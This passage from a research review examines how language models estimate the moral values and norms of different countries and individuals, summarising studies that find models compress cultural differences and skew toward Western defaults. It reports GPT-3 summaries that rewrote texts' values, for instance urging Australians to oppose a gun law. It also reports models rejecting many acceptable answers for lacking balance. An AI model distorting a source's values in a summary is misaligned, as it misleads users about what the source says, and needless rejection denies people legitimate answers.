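Moroccans and Nigerians score higher overall than New Zealanders, so a model that overestimates Western moral concern and underestimates non-Western concern can only shrink or reverse the difference. If it put New Zealand 0.2 too high and Morocco 0.2 too low, the difference between them would shrink from 0.75 to 0.35. If both errors were 0.4, New Zealanders would appear slightly more morally concerned than Moroccans. The published summaries give the direction of the errors but not their size for each country, so they don't show whether the models shrank the real differences or reversed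 them.

The only figures for Americans are earlier ones, from when Atari and colleagues were choosing questions for the MFQ-2. They tested a large pool of statements on 840 people in the United States and India. On the six care statements they kept, both countries averaged about 4.1. On the six equality statements, Indians averaged 3.3 and Americans 2.7. If a model underestimates how much people value equality, and does so more in less Westernized countries, it will also underestimate this difference.

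The same applies to purity, on which the 19 nations differed most. Averages ranged from 2.51 in Ireland to 4.19 in Egypt, so underestimating purity mainly outside the West makes the world look more uniform. The questionnaire's developers advise caution in comparing these averages, because people in different countries understood some of the purity statements differently. But that is unlikely to explain all of a 1.7-point difference on a five-point scale.

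According to Dolan, Zewail and her co-authors expected the models to stereotype as people often do, overestimating the good qualities of groups like their own and underestimating those of other groups. Because all six foundations count as virtues, this would make Western scores too high and non-Western scores too low, as they found. The errors do not match the familiar stereotype of the West as permissive and the rest of the world as pious and obedient. A model relying on that stereotype would overestimate purity in Egypt and underestimate authority in New Zealand.

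*Cultural Bias in Large Language Models* (Münker, 2025) compared the 19-nation figures with answers from six open-weight models. Each model answered the MFQ-2 50 times from the perspective of each country. The smaller Llama model understated the differences between countries, especially on authority and loyalty, where people in different countries disagree strongly. Mistral 7B's averages varied more between countries but were off in the same way for all of them. On 34 of the 36 questions, its differences between countries were no larger than chance variation among its repeated answers could produce. Qwen2.5 7B, a small Chinese model, gave reliably different answers for different countries on 34 of the 36 questions and came closest to the human averages.

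All six models did badly on Japan. Japanese respondents had the lowest average of the 19 nations on every foundation except purity, so a model that knew nothing about Japan and guessed the world average would also be further off for Japan than for almost any other nation. A model that treated the Japanese as dutiful and deferential would also guess too high. The low scores may partly reflect a reluctance to choose strong answers rather than weaker values.

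### Everyday norms in 90 societies

Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, tested newer models and reported the size of their errors. The human data came from the Global Study of Everyday Norms, in which 25,422 people in 90 societies rated how appropriate 15 behaviours (such as arguing, kissing and reading a newspaper) were in 10 situations (such as a party or a public park). Ratings of the 150 combinations ran from −2.5 (extremely inappropriate) to +2.5 (extremely appropriate).

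These are judgements about manners, and some have little to do with morality. They are useful here because they cover many ordinary questions, and a model is less likely to have been trained on published survey results about these than about abortion or divorce.

The researchers asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate the average rating that people from each society would give each scenario. They asked five times and averaged the answers. They developed their hypotheses on GPT-5 and registered them publicly before testing the other three models.

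For each scenario, they divided the standard deviation of the model's estimates across the 90 societies by that of the surveyed averages. A ratio of 1 means that the estimates vary as much between societies as the surveyed averages do, and a ratio below 1 means that they vary less, which is compression. They also calculated the correlation between the estimates and the surveyed averages across societies, which shows how well the model's estimates tracked where people find the behaviour more or less acceptable. The table gives the average of each measure over the 150 scenarios, along with the same two measures calculated across scenarios within each society.

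| Model | Spread between societies (survey = 1) | Correlation across societies | Spread between scenarios (survey = 1) | Correlation across scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | .27 | 1.58 | .86 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.43 | .24 | 1.42 | .83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.47 | .23 | 1.33 | .83 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | .33 | 1.51 | .87 |

All four models estimated differences between societies at less than half their surveyed size. Some of the surveyed variation is sampling noise, since a typical average came from only 54 ratings, but removing that noise raised the ratio of estimated to surveyed differences only to between 0.47 and 0.54. The estimated differences were smaller than the surveyed ones in 83% to 93% of scenarios, depending on the model.

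The models are also often wrong about which societies find a behaviour more acceptable. Multiplying the spread by the correlation gives a rough idea of how much of a real difference shows up in the estimates. For Claude this is 0.47 × 0.23, or about 0.11, so if people in one society rate a behaviour one point more acceptable than people elsewhere do, Claude's estimate for that society will typically be only about a tenth of a point higher. For Gemini the figure is about 0.16. The other differences the models reported between societies had little to do with the surveyed ones.

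Within each society, the models exaggerated the contrast between good and bad manners, spreading their ratings of different scenarios 33% to 58% more widely than people did. A general tendency to give moderate numbers therefore cannot explain why the models understated the differences between societies, because it would have narrowed the gaps between scenarios too. The models still understated these differences when the researchers asked for answers from 0 to 100, and when they asked directly how appropriate the behaviour was in the named society.

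The results don't look like random guessing either. Claude's answers hardly changed when the researchers repeated a question (its reliability was .94, where 1 is perfect), yet it had the lowest correlation across societies. GPT-5.4 was less consistent (.59), so chance played a larger part in its estimates. Even after the researchers corrected for noise in the survey and the models' answers, the correlations ranged only from .26 to .40.

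The models did much better on some behaviours than others. GPT-5's average correlation across societies was .62 for kissing and .58 for flirting, but .11 for reading a newspaper and .07 for talking. In general, all four models were better at telling societies apart when people's main objection to a behaviour was that it was vulgar. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that writers discuss cultural differences over vulgarity more openly, so the models had more to learn from.

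Concern about vulgarity is related to purity, the foundation that Zewail and colleagues found that the models underestimate. The two findings are compatible, because a model that scored every country exactly one point too low on purity would still rank the countries perfectly.

The human samples were mostly students (70% on average) and did not represent whole nations. But when the researchers asked GPT-5 about university students, its estimates correlated with the students' answers at .30, compared with .28 for the general question. So the models' poor performance was not due to estimating the views of an older or less educated public.

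Models may be as weak on changes over time as on differences between places. In a further test, the researchers asked four models for estimates for the present and for twenty years earlier, and compared these with two surveys taken twenty years apart. Always guessing that people had become more tolerant of a behaviour would have given the right direction for 56% of scenarios. Gemini got the direction right for 65%, but the other three models did so for only 46% to 52%.

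### Why a model can look accurate

The models' estimates have a correlation of about .85 within societies but only about .25 across them, which means they capture which behaviours people generally accept much better than how societies differ. In most societies, the estimates are also reasonably close to the local average. Averaged over the 90 societies, Claude's estimates were closer to the local average than 82% of respondents' own ratings were. For the other three models, the figures ranged from 46% to 58%.

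Studies that pool topics and countries into one correlation therefore make models look better at estimating cultural differences than they are. Suppose people in country A rate the acceptability of divorce 8 out of 10 and bribery 2, while people in country B rate them 6 and 1. A model swaps the two countries' ratings. It is wrong on both topics about which country is more permissive, but its four estimates still correlate with the true ratings at about .85 because it correctly rates bribery as less acceptable than divorce in both countries.

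Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues (2025) pooled their data in this way in *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models*. They compared models' judgements of 19 moral topics in 55 countries with the World Values Survey. Many small or older models had correlations near zero or negative, while GPT-4o's were much higher. This doesn't necessarily mean that GPT-4o estimates differences between countries better. The researchers also counted "don't know" and missing answers as 0 on a scale whose lowest real answer is 1, which makes countries with many such answers look stricter than they are.

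*EvalMORAAL* (2025) tested 20 models on the same survey and on one by the Pew Research Center. The best models matched the surveyed answers closely, though more closely for Western regions than for non-Western ones. *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* compared how much moral views vary across cultures, and found that models often fail to reproduce the full range of variation.

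Compression is common but not universal. In *Multilingual Large Language Models and Cultural Diversity* (2026), Vicario and colleagues collected moral judgements in several languages rather than naming countries. They report that attitudes to political violence became more dispersed.

### Whether models know rich societies better

Eriksson and colleagues also compared the models' errors with each society's Human Development Index, the United Nations measure that combines income, education and life expectancy. After they removed each model's overall tendency to rate behaviour in a society too strictly or too leniently, the remaining error was larger in less developed societies. The correlations between this error and the index ranged from −.52 to −.77.

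This link mostly disappeared, and for some models disappeared entirely, once the researchers controlled for two features of a society's own ratings: how unusual its pattern of norms was compared with other societies, and how sharply its people distinguished acceptable from unacceptable scenarios. More developed societies tended to have less unusual norms and draw sharper distinctions, both of which were associated with smaller errors.

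All four models exaggerated these distinctions for every society, so their estimates would fit a society that draws them sharply even if the models had no special information about it. Suppose people in one society rate scenarios from −2 to 2 and people in another from −1 to 1. A model that has no information about either society, and always guesses ratings from −2 to 2, will appear well informed about the first.

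The adjustment does not rule out Western bias in the models, though. Development and sharp distinctions were so closely correlated (.71) that the analysis can't cleanly separate them. The measure of unusualness also depends on which societies are in the study. The survey classes 38 of the 90 as Western, so a society can count as typical partly because it is Western. If the models learned their general picture of good manners mainly from text written in rich countries, its better fit to those countries is itself a form of cultural skew.

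A different analysis suggests that the models are no more ignorant of what is distinctive about non-Western societies. For each society, the researchers measured how far the models' estimates moved in response to the society's real differences from the world average. A slope of 1 would mean that a model reproduced these differences in full. The average slopes were 0.18 to 0.29 for Western societies, 0.18 to 0.33 for African ones and 0.26 to 0.44 for Asian ones. (These slopes are higher than the one-tenth calculated above because they give more weight to scenarios on which societies differ a lot, such as kissing.)

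Estimates for African societies were still less accurate overall, with correlations across scenarios of .76 to .79, compared with .86 to .91 for the West. Both results can be true if African norms are further from the average. A model that captures a quarter of every difference will be off by 0.3 points for a society that differs from the average by 0.4 points, and by 0.75 points for one that differs by a full point.

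### The answer with no society named

Eriksson and colleagues then had each model rate the 150 scenarios without naming a society, and compared those ratings with the same model's estimates for each of the 90 societies. Three of the models gave ratings closest to their estimates for the United States, while Claude's were marginally closer to its estimates for Australia. Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom were also among the closest matches.

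The models did not estimate the United States to be an average country, so that does not explain this result. When the researchers ranked the 90 societies by how close each model's estimate for a society was to its estimates for the others, the United States came between 40th and 81st.

However, the models' unprompted answers were not especially close to Americans' actual answers. When the researchers ranked the 90 surveyed profiles by closeness to each model's unprompted profile, the actual US profile came between 4th and 24th. So the unprompted profile resembles how the model portrays Americans, which is partly wrong.

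One explanation is that a model treats the setting as American unless the prompt says otherwise. Another is that it starts from a general standard of good manners and adjusts it for most countries but hardly at all for the United States. Both explanations make the United States the model's default, but neither shows that the model projects that default onto other societies. To show that, researchers would have to find that its estimates for Morocco or Vietnam err toward the default, scenario by scenario. As with prompts about an "average human being", the model may also have answered the question as one about people in general, in which case its answers would not be purely its own.

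On average, all four models rated behaviour as less acceptable than respondents did, by between 0.19 and 0.64 points. This also fits poorly with one popular idea of projection, that models read Western permissiveness into everyone, because they would then rate behaviour as too acceptable. The errors could still be projection if the models' own standards of manners are strict, which is plausible for systems that companies have trained to be polite.

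### A more favourable result on climate change

Powdthavee and Geiger (2026), in *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action*, reached a much more favourable conclusion. Their benchmark was a survey that asked 129,902 people in 125 countries whether they would give 1% of their household income to fight climate change, and what share of their compatriots they thought would. Worldwide, 69% were willing, but people believed only 43% were.

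The models had to predict the second figure for each country, which was what people believed about one another. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, was off by about 5 percentage points on average. Its predictions of the gap between real and perceived willingness correlated with the surveyed gaps at .77. The correlation was .67 for Llama 4 Maverick, .60 for GPT-4o mini, and .15 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

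For these results, the models were given each country's surveyed willingness to pay, along with its average age, education, religiosity, income and temperature. Willingness to pay was by far the best predictor of what people believed about others. An ordinary regression using the same information was about as accurate as Claude (4.8 points of error against 4.6). The correlation of .77 between the real and predicted gaps is also partly a result of how the gaps are calculated, since both subtract perceived willingness from the same surveyed willingness.

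When the models received only the country's name, which is closer to the task in the other two studies, Claude's average error was 7.6 points and Llama's was 8.1. Powdthavee and Geiger consider this reasonably accurate. But the regression explained 59% of the variation between countries, so someone who knew nothing about individual countries and guessed the true world average for each would have had an error of roughly 4.8 / √(1 − 0.59), or 7.5 points. This approximation suggests that the models, given names alone, were no more accurate than that person.

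In another test, the researchers switched the countries' names and left the other information unchanged. The errors hardly changed, which the researchers take as evidence that the models reasoned from the figures instead of recalling memorized results. It also means that the models could make their estimates without knowing anything about Peru or Pakistan, as long as they knew that people everywhere tend to judge others by themselves and to underestimate other people. The models were correctly attributing projection to the respondents rather than doing it themselves.

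The climate study therefore does not contradict the other two. A model can apply a sound general rule to a country's data and still estimate that country's values poorly without the data. Even with the data, all four models were less accurate in countries with lower incomes and less internet access.

### Which pattern the errors follow

Compression is the best-supported finding, though either projection or ignorance could produce it. Eriksson and colleagues predicted it and then confirmed it in three models, and the errors in *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* are consistent with it.

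Simple projection or ignorance would shrink the differences between societies without changing their relative sizes, so neither can explain the models' low correlations with the real ratings. Suppose three societies rate a behaviour −1, 0 and 2, and an interpreter averages each rating with its own view of 1. Its estimates will be 0, 0.5 and 1.5, which halves the differences but still correlates perfectly with the real ratings. The same would happen if it used the world average instead of its own view. The models also compressed the differences by about half, but their correlations were around .25. Their estimates must also reflect mistaken ideas about particular societies, or patchy evidence that happened to be misleading.

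Mistaken ideas about particular societies may be stereotypes, but few of these results show the usual signs of stereotyping, and the models rarely exaggerated the differences between societies. The results for Algeria and Saudi Arabia could reflect a stereotype. People in both countries answered the same Arabic questionnaire, but none of the four models recovered the differences between their answers, whether the prompt was in English or Arabic. The models may treat Arab countries as alike, or they may have too little information about either country. Researchers could test these explanations by checking whether a model's estimates for neighbouring countries resemble each other more than the surveyed answers do, and whether different models make the same mistakes about the same society.

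A reversal in the order of the two countries would be stronger evidence of stereotyping. Pulling every estimate toward one point can make Morocco's too low and New Zealand's too high, but this only narrows the gap between them and cannot reverse their order. If the country estimates behind Zewail and colleagues' results show New Zealanders as more morally concerned than Moroccans, the models must represent the two countries differently, and the Western one more favorably.

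The errors on purity are the best hint of projection in these studies. The models underestimated purity in most nations, as if their estimates were pulled toward a value below most nations' actual scores. A model that fell back on the true world average would underestimate purity in Egypt but overestimate it in New Zealand. The lower value could be the models' own view of purity, or a false idea of the world average learned from mostly Western text. The errors on authority fit projection less well, because models whose own answers lean toward self-expression should not overestimate deference in the West. Projection also doesn't easily explain GPT-4o's poor estimate for Finland, whose values its default answers matched almost perfectly.

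None of these studies reports the decisive test for projection, which is whether a model's errors follow its own answers from question to question. Eriksson and colleagues already have the data for it. For every scenario and society, researchers could fit the equation

estimate = a × surveyed average + b × world average + c × unprompted answer

If c were clearly above zero, the model's default would be affecting its estimates beyond what knowledge of the society and of the world can explain. That effect could come from the model's own view or from a mistaken idea of the world average. To tell the two apart, researchers would also have to ask the model what people worldwide would say and add that answer to the equation.

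Until someone runs that test, the errors in country estimates seem to come mainly from missing knowledge, along with mistaken ideas about particular societies. Projection may contribute, most plausibly on purity. Either way, if the engineer's manager asks a chatbot how people in China would see her refusal, he may get a sensible account of family duty in general, but he should not trust its account of how China differs from Vietnam or Japan.

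## How models read values in a person's words and choices

When a model estimates a country's values, it has little more than the country's name to go on. Users often give it more, such as a letter in which the engineer explains why she turned down the job, or an account of what she did. Interpreting these is closer to what the philosophers' interpreter does, and it should also be easier because the model has more evidence.

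### GPT-3's summaries

In 2021, an international group of researchers noticed that GPT-3 sometimes changed the values in texts it was summarizing. *The Ghost in the Machine has an American accent* (Johnson, Panai and colleagues, 2022) first reported their tests, and *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent* (Johnson, Dias Duran and colleagues, 2026) describes them in more detail. OpenAI had done little to this version of GPT-3 beyond the initial training on text, over 93% of which was in English.

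The researchers chose laws, speeches and philosophical works with clear values, drawing on their own languages and countries. They had GPT-3 summarize each English text six times. They then judged together whether each output kept the original values, using their own reading of the text as the standard.

One text came from Australia's 1996 firearms law, a response to a gunman's massacre of 35 people. The text describes gun ownership as "a privilege that is conditional on the overriding need to ensure public safety". One of the six outputs instead warned that the law would eventually bring "the end of the right to self-defense" and urged Australians to tell their representatives to vote against it. Four outputs kept the original values reasonably well.

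GPT-3 did worse on other texts. In a passage from *The Second Sex*, Simone de Beauvoir mocks the average Western man's ideal of a woman who resists him intelligently and then gives in. GPT-3 changed the passage's values in six of nine outputs, one of which included the claim that women find nice men boring and dangerous men attractive. In a 2015 speech, Angela Merkel, then the German chancellor, defended taking in refugees. GPT-3 changed the speech's values in 10 of 20 outputs, one of which included the statement, in German, "I am in favor of limiting immigration".

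Johnson and colleagues attribute these changes to American values in the training text. The firearms example fits this explanation, since 69.5% of Americans in the World Values Survey put freedom above security, compared with 51.2% of Australians. The other examples fit less clearly, since people in many countries want less immigration, and GPT-3's description of de Beauvoir's passage as a call to rape is not a typically American view. The researchers also tended to choose texts that conflict with mainstream American values, so it is hard to tell whether GPT-3 would have preserved American values more faithfully.

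The firearms output mentions a ban on semi-automatic rifles and a requirement to show a "genuine reason" for owning a gun, neither of which is in the passage, so GPT-3 may have been continuing the text rather than interpreting the law. It had probably learned from other writing about Australian gun laws, and wrote what an opponent of those laws might have written next. The output therefore expressed a value itself instead of reporting the values in the passage, as a summary should. Developers now train models to follow instructions, so this kind of failure is weak evidence about current models.

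### Morals and norms in stories

People can draw different lessons from the same story. In Aesop's fable, an ant who has worked hard refuses to share his food with a grasshopper. One reader may conclude that hard work pays off, and another that those who have plenty should share. Wu and Piper (2026), in *Lessons Without Borders?*, tested whether models reproduce this variety. They machine-translated plot summaries of 14 novels, each from a country with a different main language, into all 14 languages. For each story in each language, three people from the matching country or region each wrote a moral, giving 588 morals. Seven models wrote morals for the same stories, instructed to answer as a native speaker from the readers' country.

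Human readers supplied a range of morals, with no single one counted as correct, and Wu and Piper used software to score how similar any two morals were in meaning. The morals from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash were closer to those of individual readers than the morals of same-language readers were to one another. This was not true of the five smaller models.

A model can be closer to readers, on average, than they are to each other just by giving a middling answer. Suppose three readers' morals lie at 0, 4 and 8 on a scale. The readers are 5.3 apart on average, but a model that answers 4 is on average only 2.7 away from them.

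The two larger models' morals also varied much less between languages than the readers' did. When GPT-4o answered as an Arabic speaker, its moral for an Egyptian novel was that the pursuit of truth and inner freedom requires courage. Its moral as a Czech speaker was almost the same. For another story, the word "justice" appeared in 12 of its 14 morals. The two models also favoured values that were already common in the readers' morals, such as security and benevolence, over rarer ones such as power and pleasure. This result is less certain because language models labelled the values. In a separate survey, readers generally preferred GPT-4o's morals to human ones. Among the human morals, they slightly preferred those from their own culture.

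This is compression again, but not clearly a Western bias, because the similarity scores do not show whether the models' morals are closer to those of Western readers than to those of other readers. Culture also explained little of the variety among the readers. Two readers with different languages had an average similarity of 0.42, and sharing a language raised it by only 0.011, which could be chance. Most of the variety the models failed to reproduce was therefore between individuals.

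*Is It Bad to Work All the Time?* (Liu, Samir and colleagues, 2025) studied social norms using the plots of 80 films, 20 each from China, India, Iran and the United States. People read plots of films from their own country and wrote down norms the plots brought to mind, such as that it is immoral to have an affair while married. GPT-4o did the same. Other people from the same country then rated all the norms.

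Raters gave GPT-4o's norms an average accuracy of at least 3.8 on a scale from 1 to 5 for every country. The norms were as accurate as human-written ones for India and Iran, and 0.2 points less accurate for China. The raters also found them less stereotypical than the human-written norms, but they were more generic, which may have made them easier to agree with. Telling GPT-4o to answer as someone from the country made no clear difference, perhaps because the plot already gave enough clues.

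The stereotypes appeared when GPT-4o had to predict how people would judge a norm. Chinese raters agreed moderately that "It is bad to work all of the time". GPT-4o agreed strongly when the prompt named no country, but when it answered as someone with a Chinese background, its most likely answer was "disagree". It moved away from its default answer and overshot the real one, as we would expect from stereotyping. If it had projected its default view onto Chinese people, it would have predicted strong agreement. Similarly, it expected most Iranians to agree strongly with a norm against young bachelors living alone, while the Iranian raters were divided.

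Liu and colleagues chose these examples from 338 norms, drawn mainly from those the raters had found most stereotypical, so the examples do not show how common the error is. Most of the raters also lived in English-speaking countries, and may have been less traditional than people who had stayed in their home countries. Still, GPT-4o described a country's norms fairly accurately when it had a whole plot to work from, and relied on a stereotype when it had only a nationality and one sentence. The two tasks differ in other ways, but we would expect this contrast if evidence reduces the influence of prior assumptions.

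In another test, GPT-4o's default ratings of norms were closest to those it gave when answering as an American and furthest from those it gave when answering as a Chinese person. As with the similar result for manners, the test compared the model only with its own portrayal of each nationality.

### Judging whether an answer is acceptable

Models may also have to evaluate the values in a text. *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 4,750 questions and answers in 14 languages about public issues such as migration and religious freedom. Some answers came from websites and others from language models, including uncensored ones. The tested models had to decide whether the values in each answer were appropriate.

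Native speakers supplied the correct judgements. Two assessed each answer, and a third settled disagreements. If at least four of five language models objected to an answer the native speakers had accepted, the native speakers reviewed it again. They followed the researchers' detailed criteria. On matters of consensus, an answer fails if, for example, it excuses illegal or harmful conduct. Where reasonable views differ, it fails if it offends local sensitivities, leaves out important viewpoints or pushes one side. A single failure makes the whole answer inappropriate.

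Ten leading models from late 2025 and early 2026 agreed with the native speakers on 69% to 76% of answers when given only a general definition, and on 74% to 83% when given the criteria. A model that rejected every answer would have scored about 65%, because the published accuracy figures imply that the native speakers rejected about that share. Without the criteria, GPT-5.2 recognized 92% of the appropriate answers but only 58% of the inappropriate ones. With the criteria, it recognized 95% of the inappropriate answers but also rejected 63% of the appropriate ones.

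The models did not do best in English, as we would expect them to if a Western skew were the main cause of their errors. Without the criteria, the ten models' average agreement with native speakers was 69% in English and 76% in Arabic. With the criteria, it was 78% in English and 85% in Arabic. The questions differed between languages, so this doesn't show that the models understand Arabic speakers better. The rankings of languages were also unstable. Chinese was GPT-5.2's worst language without the criteria, at 57%, and its best with them, at 79%.

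One kind of error does resemble projection. Chen and colleagues looked at the languages and topics on which four of the models did worst. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 often rejected answers for lacking balance on matters on which people in the relevant culture broadly agree. The models may have been applying a preference for balance that they learned elsewhere. But they had written instructions to look for missing viewpoints, and may have followed them too literally.

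The test has more to do with the values a model should act on than with those it attributes to people. A model can understand exactly what a writer values and still disagree with the native speakers about whether that is acceptable, so the test does not measure value inference.

### Predicting choices, and inferring preferences from them

When the evidence is what someone did, an interpreter also needs some idea of how well people choose. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, tested what models assume about this. Suppose someone can have $40 for certain or a 50% chance of $100. The expected value of an option is the sum of its payoffs, each multiplied by its probability:

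expected value of the gamble = 0.5 × $100 + 0.5 × $0 = $50

Someone who always picks the option with the highest expected value will take the gamble, but many people would prefer the $40. The researchers had data on people's choices in 9,831 similar problems, each answered by at least 15 people. They asked five models, all released by mid-2024, to predict what a participant would choose.

When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions of people's choices had a correlation of 0.94 with the expected-value rule, while people's actual choices had a correlation of only 0.48. The other four models' correlations with the rule ranged from 0.57 to 0.93, so all five models' predictions matched the rule more closely than people's choices did. GPT-4o's predictions had a correlation of 0.61 with people's actual choices.

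When GPT-4o answered without reasoning, its predictions correlated less with the rule (0.28), but also less with people's choices (0.48). When the researchers asked it to predict monkeys' choices, its predictions were less rational and closer to what people had chosen.

Asking for a single choice might exaggerate the difference between models and people. If 60% of people would take a gamble, the best guess about any one of them is that they will take it, and a model that always guesses this way looks more consistent than people are. But the results were similar when the models had to estimate what proportion of people would choose each option.

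The reverse task is to infer preferences from choices. In an experiment from 2017, people looked at 47 choices between sets of sweets and ranked them by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked one particular sweet, X. Taking X when the alternative was A and B together suggests a stronger liking than taking X when the alternative was A alone. A standard formula treats the chooser as rational apart from random slips:

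P(chooses option j) = exp(Uⱼ) / Σₖ exp(Uₖ)

Here Uⱼ is the total value of the items in option j, and the sum runs over all the options. An observer can use the formula to infer the chooser's values from a choice. Suppose A and B are each worth 1 to the chooser, and the observer thinks X is equally likely to be worth 1 or 3.

- If the chooser takes X instead of A, the formula gives that choice a probability of 0.50 if X is worth 1, and 0.88 if X is worth 3. The chance that X is worth 3 therefore rises from 50% to 0.88 / (0.50 + 0.88), or 64%.
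- If the chooser takes X instead of A and B together, the two probabilities are 0.27 and 0.73, so the chance that X is worth 3 rises to 73%.

People's rankings correlated at 0.98 with those of rational models based on this formula. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its rankings correlated at 0.97 with people's. In a harder version, where the items were electric shocks and the chooser was trying to avoid the worst ones, the correlation between GPT-4o and people was 0.87.

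GPT-4o therefore interprets choices much as people do, and people also tend to assume that others are more rational than they really are. But the benchmark in this task came from other observers, so a high correlation does not show that GPT-4o or the observers were right about what the chooser wanted. Liu and colleagues also did not compare the models' predictions about gambles with people's predictions of what others would choose.

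### Charity about reasoning

An interpreter can assume that people reason well without assuming that they share its values. This form of charity is close to what Dogramaci calls Rationality-Max. In the task with sweets, GPT-4o had to infer from the choices alone which sweet the chooser liked. To avoid the manager's mistake, an interpreter can assume that the engineer is rational and understood the offer. It should then conclude that she cares more about staying near her parents than about the promotion, even if it would have taken the job itself.

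But an interpreter who assumes people are more rational than they are will take their mistakes for preferences. If the engineer wanted the job but put off replying until the deadline had passed, the interpreter will conclude that she did not want it.

The gambles do not fully separate reasoning from values. Someone who takes the certain $40 may be reasoning well but dislike risk, or may need the first $40 much more than the next $60. A model that expects this person to gamble could be wrong about what they care about. It could even be projecting, because when researchers asked GPT-4o what "you" would choose, its choices also followed the expected-value rule closely (correlation 0.90). But that prompt was meant to make the model simulate a participant, so the answers may not show the model's own attitude to risk.

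### False consensus with an assigned opinion

*People will agree what I think* (Choi, Hong and Kim, 2024) looked for projection more directly by giving language models the four stories from Ross and colleagues' questionnaire on false consensus. It tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Llama 2 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. Each model played the part of 40 undergraduates, half of them Korean and half European American, with equal numbers of men and women. Besides the supermarket commercial, the stories were about whether to write a term paper alone or in a group, whether to pay or contest a speeding ticket that contained errors, and how to vote on space research.

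The researchers told the model which option its character had chosen and asked what percentage of people would choose the same. They ran every character with both options. The effect is the difference between the two estimates of how many people would choose the first option. For example, Claude 3 estimated on average that 61% of people would agree to the supermarket's request when its character had agreed, and that 35.5% would agree when its character had refused, an effect of 25.5 percentage points. The table shows the effect for each story and model.

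| Story | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Llama 2 70B | Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Term paper | 0.3 | 20.0 | 11.3 | 0.9 |
| Supermarket | 8.3 | 25.5 | 1.0 | 40.5 |
| Speeding ticket | 2.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 9.3 |
| Space research | 20.0 | 9.1 | 17.8 | 3.3 |

All but the four smallest of the 16 effects were statistically significant, but their sizes varied widely. On the supermarket story, the effect was 1 point for Llama 2 and 40.5 for Mixtral, compared with nearly 20 among the students in Ross and colleagues' study. The characters' nationality made no consistent difference. GPT-4's effect on the supermarket story was 15.5 points for Korean characters and 1 point for Americans, while Claude 3's effect on the space research story was 1 point for Koreans and 17.3 for Americans.

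Choi and colleagues assigned the models' opinions because the models' own choices hardly varied. In 12 of the 16 combinations of model and story, the model made the same choice for all 40 characters, which left no opposing group to compare. Because the opinions were assigned, these results do not show that the models project opinions of their own. The effect may instead come from accurate role-play, since real students show the same bias.

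The models may also just have been suggestible. When the researchers added an argument against the choice they had assigned, the effect on the supermarket story reversed in all four models, with Claude 3's going from 25.5 to −29.5 points. The estimates followed the argument more than the choice. Asking the models to reason first had mixed results. With the most elaborate method, which has the model reconsider its reasoning before answering, Claude 3's effect on the same story almost disappeared, but GPT-4's rose from 8.3 to 24.5 points.

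Suggestibility could matter in ordinary use because projection could start with the user. If the manager tells a chatbot that he would have taken the promotion and asks how many people would do the same, the chatbot may give a higher figure than if he had said he would refuse.

When they were free to choose in the speeding ticket scenario, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Mixtral contested the ticket as every one of their 40 characters. Yet all three estimated that most people would pay, whichever choice the researchers assigned. This suggests that the models were not projecting their own choices, since projection would have led them to expect most people to contest the ticket. Choi and colleagues suspect that safety training made the models treat contesting a ticket as improper when estimating what other people would do.

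One story is not enough to rule out projection. To repeat Ross and colleagues' test properly, researchers would need models whose unprompted answers differ.

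## Where the skew enters in training, and what reduces it

A model's answers may skew toward rich Western societies because of the text it learned from, the later training that made it an assistant, or the language of the prompt. Researchers can test each explanation by changing one of these factors and checking whether the skew changes. So far, no single cause accounts for all of it. Giving a model survey answers from the people it is supposed to represent reduces the skew more than naming their country does, but it doesn't remove the cause.

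### The text a model learns from

Models should know least about societies whose members write little online. *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* (2024) compared GPT-4o's errors about the values of different societies with the number of websites in each society's language. The language's online presence accounted for about 44% of the variation in accuracy. The correlation was weaker when languages widely spoken in other countries were excluded, so some societies may benefit from text written elsewhere.

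This correlation has another possible explanation. Rich countries have more websites, and a model can look well informed about them just because its usual answers happen to fit, as with everyday manners.

*NaijaFacts* (2026) helps separate a lack of knowledge from difficulty with a language by testing models on facts about Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States, in English and four languages spoken in Nigeria. Switching from English to Yoruba lowered accuracy by 22 to 24 percentage points on the British and American questions, but by only 9 on the Nigerian ones, because the models already did badly on those in English. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 kept nearly all their British and American knowledge in the Nigerian languages, while Qwen3 and Mistral Large 3 kept about a third. Although the test covered facts rather than values, the results suggest that the strongest models are held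 back less by the language of a question than by what they never learned.

Training a model on different text is a more direct test. AceGPT, a model with extra training on Arabic text, refused a question needed to place it on the cultural map. Even when Nguyen and Ahmad made generous allowances for the refusal, its answers did not move toward Arab values. They conclude that the Western lean has less to do with training text than with the ten English-language questions researchers use to measure it. One small model is weak evidence for that conclusion. According to *Measuring the Machine*, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2024) found that older models matched survey answers better when both their training text and the prompt's language suited the culture.

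Models from different countries offer a rougher comparison. Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026, *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*) tested Google's Gemma3-12B, the Polish model Bielik-11B and the Chinese model Qwen3-4B on one survey question, which asks people to rate how important God is in their lives from 1 to 10. Chinese respondents average 2.8, Slovaks 6.4 and Americans 6.7. The Slovaks stood in for Poles, whom the survey's seventh wave did not cover. The researchers had each model answer as 63 kinds of people, who differed in country, sex, age and education, and measured how far its answers were from those of real respondents on a scale from 0 to 1.

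Qwen's distance from the Chinese (0.436) was the largest between any model and any country, because it mostly answered 7 or 8 on their behalf. Bielik was also closest to the Chinese (0.173), not the Slovaks (0.249). Czolgowski and Iyasele conclude that no model favours its home country, but their evidence on Gemma is inconsistent. They say Gemma answered 7 for almost everyone, yet report a distance of only 0.199 from the Chinese. A model that answered 7 for the Chinese, who average 2.8, would be at least (7 − 2.8) / 9, or about 0.47, away. If their description is right, Gemma fits Americans best after all.

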